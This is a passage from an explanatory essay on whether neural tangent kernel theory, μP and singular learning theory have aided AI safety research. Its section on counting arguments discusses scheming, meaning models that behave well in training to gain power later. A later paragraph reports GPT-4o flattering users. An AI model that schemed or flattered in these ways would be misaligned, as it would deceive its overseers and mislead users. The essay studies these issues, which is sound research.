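Jacot and colleagues proved that this straight-line approximation becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, the kernel of a randomly initialized network approaches a fixed formula that depends on the depth, the type of unit and the spread of the initial weights, and the kernel stays constant throughout training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to finite networks that are sufficiently wide.

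### The hope among alignment researchers

Quanta Magazine (2021) reported a general hope that the equivalence might extend beyond idealized networks and explain why practical ones work so well. Some alignment researchers had been following the mathematics for the same reason. *Recent Progress in the Theory of Neural Networks*, an early review on the Alignment Forum, judged this research not yet directly useful for alignment, but its author thought understanding networks' implicit bias could later be crucial for choosing which kinds of model to build and monitoring what they had learned.

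The most specific proposal came from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post written there under the supervision of John Wentworth, opens with the CoinRun agent and traces its mistake to the network's prior, meaning the solutions a network favours before seeing any data. The kernel supplies such a prior. For any set of answers to the training and test inputs together, the log probability is, apart from a constant,

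−½ Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ

where cᵢ is the size of the i-th eigenvector pattern in those answers. Patterns with large eigenvalues are cheap. In the example above, a difference between the two answers costs a hundred times as much as a shared pattern of the same size. In principle, a researcher could compute this quantity once for the answers of a coin-seeking agent and once for those of an agent that runs to the end, and predict whichever was more probable.

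The post concluded that this shows "not too much" about alignment. In its small demonstration, most of the eigenvectors were sine waves, and nobody knows how to express a concept such as deception as a combination of sine waves. The demonstration itself was also in doubt. One of the people behind it tested more points on a tiny network trained on five examples, found that the prior favoured values far from what the network had learned, and suspected a mistake in the theory or the code.

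### Why features do not change

The more basic problem is that networks in this limit do not learn features. Suppose a network's output is the sum of its n hidden units' activities, each multiplied by a weight of about 1/√n. With 10,000 units, each weight is about 0.01. Training can then raise the output by 1 by changing each unit's activity by only 0.01 in the helpful direction, because 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With a million units, each activity needs to change by only 0.001. At infinite width, training can change the output as much as necessary without changing any single unit's activity.

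Any useful feature must therefore be present in the random initial network. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, an Alignment Forum post, points out that this is unlikely for a feature as complex as a car detector. A transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello is a clear counterexample to the kernel picture. It developed an internal representation of the board, which a random network would almost never contain. Safety researchers who search a model for a hidden goal are also looking for something it learned, which a theory without feature learning leaves out.

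Jacot and colleagues show that the small changes in the lower layers add up, and their formula for the kernel has a separate term for this learning. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that only the last layer learns, as Chan suggests in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) goes further than Jacot and colleagues and argues from the combined changes within each layer that infinite width "does not imply static features".

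Whether these collective changes count as feature learning is partly a matter of definition, but transfer between tasks gives a practical test. Training an infinitely wide network on one task does not change its kernel, so it begins a second task with the same measure of similarity between inputs and only a different starting point. Language models depend on pretraining for much more than a different starting point, because post-training draws on what the model has already learned.

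In the comments on the Alignment Forum post, Wentworth was at first sceptical of this argument. He suggested that useful features might be combinations of many units, which could change even if single units did not. The post's author replied that almost no combinations change appreciably, and then found two studies as evidence. One, on transfer learning with tangent kernels, had first trained its network in the ordinary way because this helped it learn good representations. The other had compared trained networks with the kernels of the same finite networks, and the kernels' accuracy was lower by 0.5 percentage points on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on part of ImageNet. Wentworth said this evidence moved him moderately towards the view that kernels do not learn features.

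### Kernels compared with real networks

On easier tasks, kernels come surprisingly close to real networks. Lee and colleagues found excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linear approximations, including for a type of network that engineers used. Arora and colleagues calculated the exact kernel for an infinitely wide 11-layer convolutional network, which reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was 5 or 6 percentage points below the matching finite network, which they had trained without some standard aids. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89% with extra image processing and a related kernel that corresponds to training only the last layer. That matched AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 started the deep learning boom.

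A small gap in accuracy can hide a large difference in how two methods learn. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how quickly errors fell as the training set grew. The task was to tell computer-generated pictures of dogs from those of horses. Error fell roughly as n^−β, where n is the number of training images:

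| Method | β | Fall in error with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0.307 | 4.1-fold |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 2.7-fold |
| Kernel of the finite network at initialization | 0.185 | 2.3-fold |

The gap persisted across different optimizers, stopping points and learning rates within a practical range. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels in the first layer had almost the same exponent, about 0.28. But on a fixed training set, extremely wide networks performed worse, and their performance approached that of the infinite kernel.

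Vyas and colleagues also tracked the kernel of a finite network and found that it kept improving until almost the end of training, whereas in the theory it stays constant. They note that the equivalence applies when a network's width is much larger than its number of training examples, while in nearly all practical networks the width is much smaller. Their experiments covered small image tasks, and they do not claim that the gap appears for every architecture and dataset.

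Nobody knows how well kernels would do on much harder problems, because using them there takes too much computation. They require the similarity of every pair of examples, which is about 1.6 trillion numbers for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and the time needed to solve the resulting equations grows with the cube of the number of examples. There is therefore the least direct evidence about the hardest tasks, which matter most for safety.

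### Lazy training, rich training and grokking

Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues named the kernel regime "lazy" because the weights barely move, and showed that finite networks can enter it too. Simon and colleagues reproduce one of their experiments, in which a network with 200 hidden units is trained to match a network with three. The researchers multiplied the larger network's output by a constant. With a constant of 30, tiny changes in the weights were enough to match the target, so the loss fell while the units stayed almost where they had started. With a constant of 0.1, the weights had to grow substantially, and the units gathered around the three directions that the target network used. This regime is called rich, or feature-learning.

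The distinction suggests an explanation for grokking. In 2023, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed that a network groks when it starts lazy and becomes rich late in training. It first fits its training examples using its initial features, which generalize badly, and only later learns features suited to the task. They produced grokking without weight decay in a two-layer network learning a polynomial, and could lengthen or remove the delay by changing the scale of the network's output. This may explain why the general circuit grows slowly, which the circuit-efficiency account doesn't explain. But the analysis covers a simple network on a simple task, and a developer can't use it to predict when a language model will make such a change.

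The kernel of a real network changes during training, so a kernel computed from the trained weights can reflect what the network has learned. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) uses this kernel instead of the one at initialization. In Anthropic's toy models of superposition, its leading eigenvectors matched the known features. In a small network trained to add modulo 29, the kernel had two groups of large eigenvalues. One was present before training, and the other appeared at around epoch 90, when the network grokked. The second group matched the sums and differences of waves that the network used to add.

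This could be useful to interpretability researchers, who usually have to guess which parts of a network to examine. The accompanying post, *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, presents transformers as the next test. In both experiments, Lin already knew which features to expect. The second group of eigenvalues also appeared at the same time as the jump, so it gave little warning.

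### Mean-field limits and hyperparameter transfer

In 2018 several groups studied an alternative to the kernel limit, using two-layer networks in which each unit's contribution to the output is multiplied by 1/n instead of 1/√n. With 10,000 units, each unit's activity is multiplied by 0.0001, so every activity has to change by about 1 to raise the output by 1. The features therefore change however wide the network is. Theorists call this a mean-field limit because they track the distribution of all the units instead of each one separately. Simon and colleagues regard it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

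Greg Yang extended this idea to deep networks and derived maximal update parameterization (μP) from it. One of its rules sets the learning rate η for hidden layers trained with Adam, a popular optimizer. A unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from n units in the layer below. Each Adam step changes each weight by about η, and these changes tend to push the unit's input in the same direction, so one step changes that input by about nη. To keep this change the same size in a wider network, η must shrink in proportion to 1/n. An engineer who finds that 0.004 works best for hidden layers 256 units wide should use 0.000125 for layers 8,192 units wide.

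Engineers call this hyperparameter transfer. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the results to train a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3. Their version outperformed the published one, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run.

μP improved Chan's opinion of theory in April 2026. He had thought of it as the achievement of one exceptional person. On rereading the literature, he saw that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain, which calculated how signals pass through the layers of a random network. Chan now credits this tradition with cumulative progress and with predictions that held up in practice. He would recommend it to newcomers who like mathematics. He still thinks that a theory of why networks generalize, or of which features they learn, is far from established.

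One person who read about μP because of Chan's post commented that it might help with tuning but seemed unlikely to lead to a deep understanding relevant to safety. Someone, evidently Chan, agreed in reply that μP "by itself is not relevant to safety" and said he had raised it as evidence against the claim that theory has no successes. That is a fair use of the example, and μP may also benefit safety slightly and indirectly, because experiments on small models are a better guide to large ones if both are well tuned. But μP also helps developers build powerful models more cheaply. Safety researchers have discussed the mean-field limits themselves, but no evaluation or safeguard seems to use them.

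Another commenter recommended Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida's book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which starts from the kernel limit and adds finite-width corrections that bring back feature learning. Vyas and colleagues tested some related extensions and found that the quantities these theories hold constant also change significantly during training.

### Data attribution and fine-tuning

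Kernels are more directly useful for data attribution, because they let us calculate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. In the worked example, the output for the new input was 2.6. Without the second training example, it would be 3 × 50.3/50.5, or 2.99, so that example lowered the output by 0.39. Reading the terms in the original sum, 51.3 and −48.7, as the two examples' effects would be badly misleading.

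In 2023, Sung Min Park and colleagues applied this idea to real networks in a method called TRAK. It linearizes a network around its trained weights, compresses the gradients to make the calculation feasible, and averages the results over several trained models.

The best-known safety research on attribution used influence functions, a method from statistics that singular learning theory has since given a Bayesian version. In that study, also from 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated which training passages had most influenced the answers of language models with up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, the influential passages tended to share a theme with the answer, while in smaller ones they often shared only words. Influence functions are decades older than the tangent kernel, so attribution would exist without it. The kernel mainly gave researchers another way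 to compute attribution and a clearer idea of when it should work. No developer appears to have published a case in which kernel-based attribution changed a deployed model.

Fine-tuning may be the best remaining prospect for applying the neural tangent kernel to safety. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the linear regime during fine-tuning. In one of the studies they cite, a kernel calculated from a pretrained model performed about as well as real fine-tuning on some language tasks. This is plausible even though kernels describe pretraining badly, because the pretrained model has already learned its features. If the approximation also held for safety training, a developer could estimate how teaching a model to refuse one request would change its answers to others. But safety training can be long and may change features too.

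### Counting arguments about scheming

Infinite-width theory also bears on a dispute about whether training is likely to produce schemers, models that behave well during training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a counting argument for expecting them. The argument is that almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well in training, while a model that behaves well for other reasons needs a much more specific goal. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming, so if training picks from all the models that earn high reward, it seems more likely to pick a schemer. Carlsmith gave some weight to a loose version of this argument, and he put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

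Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Of the functions that fit any given training set, far more give nonsense on other inputs than give sensible answers. Yet trained networks usually generalize well, so counting the possible functions must be a bad guide to which one training finds.

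Work on wide networks helps explain why trained networks often generalize instead of memorizing their examples. The functions computed by random, infinitely wide networks follow a known distribution, called a Gaussian process, so theorists can calculate how likely such a network is to compute a given function. Chris Mingard and colleagues found around 2020 that ordinary training arrives at particular functions about as often as drawing networks at random and keeping those that fit the data. These draws strongly favour simple functions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand functions memorize the examples, each with a probability of one in a billion, while a single function that generalizes has a probability of one in 10,000. The function that generalizes is then a hundred times as likely as all the others together.

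Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had refuted an argument that counts functions, when it should count ways of implementing a function. He argued that this second count already favours simplicity. It therefore makes memorizing unlikely, but might not do the same for scheming, because a schemer could have a very simple goal and work out for itself that it should behave well. Carlsmith had also considered this possibility. He thought that any advantage in simplicity was probably small and that a schemer's extra reasoning would take effort.

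The mathematics can't settle whether training is likely to produce a schemer. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* points out in its discussion that the proofs in Mingard's work show that any function random networks often compute must be simple, but not that random networks often compute every simple function. So even a proof that scheming is simple would not show that training is likely to find it. The discussion also questions whether the match between training and random drawing holds for complex tasks, since drawing infinitely wide networks at random involves no feature learning. Belrose and Pope are right that a bare count is weak evidence, but its failure isn't evidence that schemers are unlikely. Showing that would require comparing the probabilities of schemers and honest models, and the kernel prior can't yet represent either.

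### What safety took from the kernel

The neural tangent kernel influenced beliefs largely through its failure to account for real networks, which gave researchers a measurable reason to think that those networks owe much of their performance to learned features. Work on priors also made crude counting arguments harder to defend. The kernel had a small effect on safety research agendas, mostly through a few reviews and projects such as Lin's. It has supplied research tools for attribution and possibly for finding features, though safety teams could get attribution from older statistics. The clear success in practice is hyperparameter transfer, which changed how engineers train models but did not make those models safer. Researchers did learn something about real networks from an exact solution for an idealized one, but they could not use it to predict what a particular model would learn.

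## Singular learning theory and its use in safety work

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book. It relates which solutions a learner tends to reach to the shape of the loss around each one. Unlike kernel theory, it deals with networks of ordinary width. A small group of researchers took it up because they thought it could help make AI safe, and founded the research organisation Timaeus in October 2023. Their record is a good test of whether a theory chosen to improve safety can produce tools that other people use.

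### The learning coefficient

Roughly, a model is singular if its weights can change in some way without changing the function it computes. The two-weight network described earlier is a simple case. Its loss depends only on the product ab, so the best solutions form a curve instead of a single point.

Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures how much freedom of this kind a solution allows. Take all the weight settings near the solution whose loss is within ε of its lowest value. As ε shrinks, their volume V shrinks roughly as

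V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

If the loss rises like a bowl in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. With two weights, λ is then 1, and halving ε halves the area. In the two-weight network, the loss rises only when the weights move off the curve, so λ is ½ and halving ε leaves 71% of the area. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example, a loss of a²b⁴, for which λ is ¼ and 84% of the area remains. A solution with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that its weights can be less exact.

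Simplicity affects which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and, as data arrive, shifts probability towards the settings that fit. After n examples, the probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Watanabe proved that when n is large

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the solution's average loss on the examples. Lower free energy means higher probability, so the learner trades accuracy against simplicity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and a coefficient of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.4 and a coefficient of 50. Their free energies are:

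| Examples (n) | Simple solution | Accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 745 |
| 3,000 | 1,580 | 1,600 |
| 3,500 | 1,832 | 1,808 |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 4,461 |

The accurate solution becomes more probable than the simple one when n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. In this example the ratio is 40/0.1 = 400, which puts the threshold at about 3,230 examples. The switch is very sharp. At 3,000 examples the simple solution is about 600 million times as probable as the accurate one, while at 3,500 the accurate one is about 17 billion times as probable. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can move the threshold when n is small.

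Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that a learner with too little data will learn a simple, misaligned policy instead of the more accurate one the developers want. This can happen even when the reward is correct and the learner could represent the right policy.

The arithmetic also supports the usual advice to train on situations where different goals lead to different behavior. If the situations in which the two solutions act differently become ten times rarer in training, the difference in loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the threshold rises to about 42,600 examples. But a developer can't use the formula to determine whether the intended policy is the simpler one. That depends on the network and the data, and nobody knows how to work it out in advance for a large model.

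### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Mathematicians know the exact coefficient for only a few kinds of network. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate a local learning coefficient, which describes the loss around one particular trained network. They disturb the trained weights, w*, and measure how much the loss rises. At each step their sampler moves the weights slightly downhill, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise:

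change in w = (δ/2) × [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

Here δ is the step size, γ is the strength of the pull, and β is 1/log n. After many steps, the estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at w*)

With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086. If the sampled weights have an average loss 0.02 higher than the trained weights, the estimate is 1,086 × 0.02, or about 21.7. Disturbing the weights of a simple solution raises its loss less, so its estimate is lower.

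Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, for which another mathematician had recently derived the true coefficients. Their estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. When they trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) gave lower estimated coefficients and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases. Nobody knows the true coefficient of ResNet18, so these estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar networks. Linear networks are the best available check, but they can't show that the sampler works equally well on a transformer.

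### Stages in small transformers

Researchers at Timaeus hoped to use the coefficient to track how a network develops during training. They call this approach developmental interpretability, by analogy with biologists who study an embryo to understand the adult animal. In the research on induction heads and grokking, people could measure a hidden change only after analysing the finished mechanism. The coefficient could help with this problem because researchers can estimate it without knowing the mechanism.

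Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights on ordinary text. They estimated its coefficient throughout training, smoothed the resulting curve, and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model that matched the stages:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
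|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | To use position, and to complete common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | To attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | To copy with induction heads, which brought in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large numbers. Its coefficient fell markedly over the same period, which was a useful sign of a change that a developer watching only the average loss would have missed. Simpler statistics based on the curvature of the loss did not show the stages clearly in this model.

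Other training runs went through similar stages, but the stages and abilities match less closely than the table suggests. Hoogland and colleagues chose which abilities to look for, and they found nothing to explain the last stage in either model. They describe the two models as case studies and do not claim to have shown that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied the measurement to individual attention heads, varying one head's weights at a time while holding all other weights fixed. The heads' coefficients started out similar and diverged during training, and heads with the same function followed similar curves. Heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with high coefficients, while those that followed a simple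 rule, such as copying or matching brackets, ended with low ones.

Wang and colleagues could also change the text on which they measured the loss. Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a higher coefficient on computer code. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they removed it, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and other syntax, as expected. This is good evidence that the method can show researchers something they did not already know, although they needed an ordinary ablation to confirm it. The measurements also led them to a previously unknown circuit for predicting longer sequences. They trust the order of the heads' coefficients more than the values, which they cannot check.

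### Linking parts of a model to its data

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, defines a quantity called a susceptibility, which estimates how a component such as an attention head would respond if one kind of text became slightly more common in the training data. The researchers estimate this without retraining the model. They disturb the component's weights and record, for each disturbance, how much the loss rises overall and how much it rises on a particular token. The component probably helps to predict that token if the two tend to rise together, and probably works against the prediction if one tends to rise when the other falls.

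In the 3-million-weight transformer, these measurements separated the induction heads from heads that predict common sequences. They had very little correlation with the loss on each token or with the effect of removing a head. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that susceptibilities are more useful than established measurements. *Embryology of a Language Model* used susceptibilities to make pictures of a model's development. Besides the known induction circuit, the pictures showed an unfamiliar structure that seems to count spacing characters. Models trained from different random seeds developed in much the same way.

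In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million weights. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities into 510 clusters, such as words that open a sentence, exponents in formulas, and the left brackets of multiple-choice answers. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, so they are unlikely to be specific to the small one.

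The agreement with sparse autoencoders supports both methods, since they work on different principles. The unmatched half is harder to interpret because it could contain structure that the autoencoders missed, differences between the two models, or noise. The clusters are mostly about grammar, formatting and code. An auditor looking for deception needs to find a much more abstract pattern, and would need examples of it to measure the model's response.

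*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applies the sampler to a task closer to developers' needs, estimating which training examples affected a given answer. If changes to the weights that raise the loss on a training passage also tend to raise the loss on the answer, the passage probably supported the answer. Traditional influence functions require the inverse of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries, and in a singular model it generally has no inverse, so researchers have to approximate. Sampling avoids the Hessian, but researchers must choose other settings, such as how strongly to pull the sampled weights towards the trained ones.

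The other application uses susceptibilities to guide training. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet used them to identify the tokens that most strongly engage the induction circuit, then gave those tokens more or less weight in training to influence how the circuit formed. If this worked for harmful tendencies, developers could adjust their data to prevent them. But researchers already know how to find induction heads, whereas developers would first have to identify the mechanism behind a harmful tendency.

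### Stages in reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues, most of them at Timaeus, extended Watanabe's formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible score. They tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In about 40% of training episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere.

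The mouse typically went through three stages. It first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply between stages while the estimated coefficient rose. Across 25 training runs, the coefficient averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. If training had stopped during the second stage, the mouse would have been a clear example of goal misgeneralization, much like the CoinRun agent.

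Elliott and colleagues had predicted both the sudden drops in regret and the accompanying rise in the coefficient. The second prediction is more informative, because other researchers had already seen reinforcement learning proceed in stages. But almost any sensible measure of complexity should rise as an agent learns to take account of the cheese, so the result doesn't strongly favour this theory over others. The team also chose the settings for these 25 runs to make two transitions as common as possible. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the middle stage.

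### Bayesian learners and gradient descent

The most basic objection to all this work is that developers do not train networks by Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner weighs every region of the weights at once, while gradient descent moves a single setting of the weights in small steps and may never reach a solution with lower free energy. The formula's n also counts examples, not steps. Elliott and colleagues treat the number of episodes seen so far as n, but they acknowledge that nobody has worked out exactly how Bayesian learning and gradient descent are related.

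Gradient descent alone can also make learning happen in stages. Saxe derived a series of fairly sudden learning steps for linear networks without assuming a Bayesian learner. Plateaus and drops in the loss are therefore weak evidence for singular learning theory.

Supporters reply that the two processes behave similarly where researchers can compare them. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied very small networks based on Anthropic's toy models of superposition. Both Bayesian learning and gradient descent switched abruptly between arrangements of the features, and the estimated coefficient changed suddenly at the same points. Chen and colleagues proposed that each such jump in ordinary training has a Bayesian counterpart. The hypothesis is testable, but results from such small networks are weak evidence about models with billions of weights.

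Timaeus cites a more demanding case, in which Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of regression tasks. Models trained on few tasks memorised them, while models trained on many learned a general method. Models trained on an intermediate number first learned the general method and later replaced it with memorised solutions. The learning coefficient of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks, so the theory can explain why that solution eventually became too complex to be favoured. Varma and colleagues explain grokking similarly, but use the size of the weights in place of the learning coefficient. The intermediate case is worrying for safety because further training removed a more general solution that the model had learned.

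Some of the evidence does not fit the standard Bayesian account, in which a learner accepts a higher coefficient in return for a lower loss. The coefficient of Hoogland's language model fell while the model was developing previous-token heads, and the coefficient of the regression model fell for most of its training. Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering the coefficient at a constant loss would also lower the free energy, so the falls are compatible with the formula. This does not explain why they happened when they did, which the team regards as an open problem.

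"Phase transition" also means different things in this literature. For a Bayesian learner, it is a rapid shift of probability between regions as n passes a threshold. In the mouse experiment, a phase is a period of roughly constant regret, which the team identifies by checking whether the agent's behaviour is within a chosen distance of a standard pattern. Hoogland and colleagues more cautiously refer to "developmental stages" and expect changes in larger models to be gradual. Their fourth stage took 8,500 steps, as long as the first three together. The precise Bayesian result may therefore not apply to every stage that researchers have found, which limits its use for predicting sudden dangers.

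### Measurements on models with billions of weights

Timaeus announced in early 2025 that it had applied its main techniques to models with billions of weights, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". It reported that a few hundred samples were often enough for consistent results even in large models, and that anyone with the resources to train a model could also sample from it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) supports the claim about size, citing applications to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion.

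Consistent results can still be wrong, and Ji and colleagues found a serious problem with the standard sampler at this scale. With the usual pull towards the trained weights, the sampler moves each weight by several times that weight's size and changes the model's predictions, so the samples describe a wide area around the trained model instead of its immediate surroundings. If the pull is strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflects little except the pull itself. Earlier papers had acknowledged related difficulties. The theory assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true partway through training. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that measuring a local coefficient means choosing how large an area to examine. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the sampler needed tuning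 to remain numerically stable, and its settings differed between experiments.

Ji and colleagues then compared the geometry of the loss with a mechanism they had identified independently in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights and 154 saved training checkpoints. They intervened on the model's internal activity and found a five-stage circuit for closing nested brackets correctly, as in ( [ ] ). They then measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers), keeping the disturbances small enough to preserve the model's predictions.

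If the geometry reflects the mechanism, a component should become harder to disturb as the model comes to rely on it. Ji and colleagues found that changes in curvature between successive checkpoints correlated moderately (median 0.51) with changes in the effect of removing a component. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so it would not help much in identifying the components responsible for a new ability. A count of the tightly constrained directions was more specific to individual components, but it did not follow a circuit component's growth after it had formed.

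The curvature measure in this test was the Fisher information, which statisticians and engineers used long before anyone estimated a local learning coefficient. Near a trained network, the estimate of the coefficient is the sum of a term that depends on the Fisher information and some corrections. Researchers therefore have to show that the corrections provide useful information, and they have barely begun to do so for large models. The coefficient did better than simpler curvature statistics in Hoogland's comparison, but the model had only 50,000 weights.

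Ji and colleagues also note that geometric measurements cannot by themselves show which computation has changed, a limit that better sampling would not remove. A developer could run them automatically throughout training and notice that something was forming, without learning whether it was an ability to close brackets or a tendency to deceive. An evaluator could still use the measurements to decide when to look more closely. This would be valuable if false alarms were rare, but the experiments described here did not measure how often they occur.

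### Use outside the founding group

Watanabe's statistical methods have been useful outside deep learning for years. Lau and colleagues cite their use in choosing between models, including in a 2020 study of how unevenly Covid-19 spread. In AI, most of the main results come from Timaeus and its collaborators, several of them at the University of Melbourne. The study by Ji and colleagues is an important exception, because a separate academic group considered the theory worth testing on a large model and improved how researchers apply it. The surrounding field is still small. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that it has 10 to 50 full-time researchers, and some of the work it lists doesn't use singular learning theory.

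In its early 2025 report, Timaeus described two projects with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One would try to determine whether a model had passed an evaluation by memorising answers or by a more general method. The other would study how compressible a model's weights are, which affects how easily a thief could copy them out of a company's computers. Timaeus hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months.

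The first project addresses a real need, because evaluators often cannot tell whether a model scored well through ability or because it had already seen the questions. But a partnership with an evaluator does not show that the evaluator adopted the tools. A laboratory might also use them privately, though the most informative public evidence comes from the theory's own supporters.

In June 2026, Timaeus's leaders and members of AISI's Alignment Team launched a non-profit called Resolution, initially named Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given up a tenured post to direct research at Timaeus. They wrote in the launch announcement that several non-profits were working on alignment theory but that none had yet succeeded in "affecting how deep learning works at frontier scale". This statement concerns frontier training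 more directly than evaluation. But because the founders had every reason to mention a success of their own, it strongly suggests that Timaeus had not by then achieved the practical effect it had hoped for.

Resolution's founders say adoption has been slow partly because small organisations struggle to pay for the engineering, security and computing that frontier work requires. They plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to automate much of the research with AI. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. More engineers could run the sampler on larger models, but Ji's results suggest that researchers also need to establish what it measures in those models.

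The new organisation, Resolution, later announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Timaeus had about $2.5 million for 2025, so even the base is more than forty times as much, though it has to last longer than a year. The grant shows that a major funder has confidence in the people and in theoretical research. It isn't evidence that singular learning theory works, because Resolution also plans to study other subjects, such as scalable oversight and game theory.

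Singular learning theory has had its largest effect on research agendas. It gave a group of safety researchers a programme, and later a central place in one of the largest organisations devoted to alignment theory. It has changed beliefs less, mainly by giving a precise reason to expect that training may favour a simple but unwanted solution. It has also produced several research tools that outsiders can use and at least one group has tested. There is no public sign that it has changed procedures for deployed models.

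The case that these tools depended on theory is stronger than it is for scaling laws or induction heads, because the mathematics came first. The local learning coefficient and its estimator come directly from Watanabe's formula, and the refined versions and susceptibilities build on them. Without his work, researchers might still have tracked the flatness of the loss during training, as they had already measured it by perturbing trained weights before anyone estimated a local learning coefficient.

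Resolution's founders do not expect singular learning theory to be enough for alignment. They think it might show when and how to intervene in training (the "knobs") but not what behaviour to aim for (the settings), which they hope scalable oversight will supply. Knowing when and how to intervene would still be a major advance, because developers currently choose most of their interventions by trial and error.

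## Whether theory, experiment or interpretability deserves the credit

While Timaeus was adapting Watanabe's mathematics, developers were adopting safety methods that did not draw on it. The third view of the record is that most progress on safety has come from experiments, engineering and interpretability, and that theory has contributed little.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives interpretability little credit either, although it is his own field. He thinks the gains in safety have come mostly from behavioural tests, trial-and-error changes to training, and good software design. His example is GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering to its users in 2025. People noticed the problem in its answers and found the causes by informal analysis. OpenAI then fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model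 receives before a conversation. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the flattery to a circuit or particular weights. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects such tests to fail eventually.

### Where current methods came from

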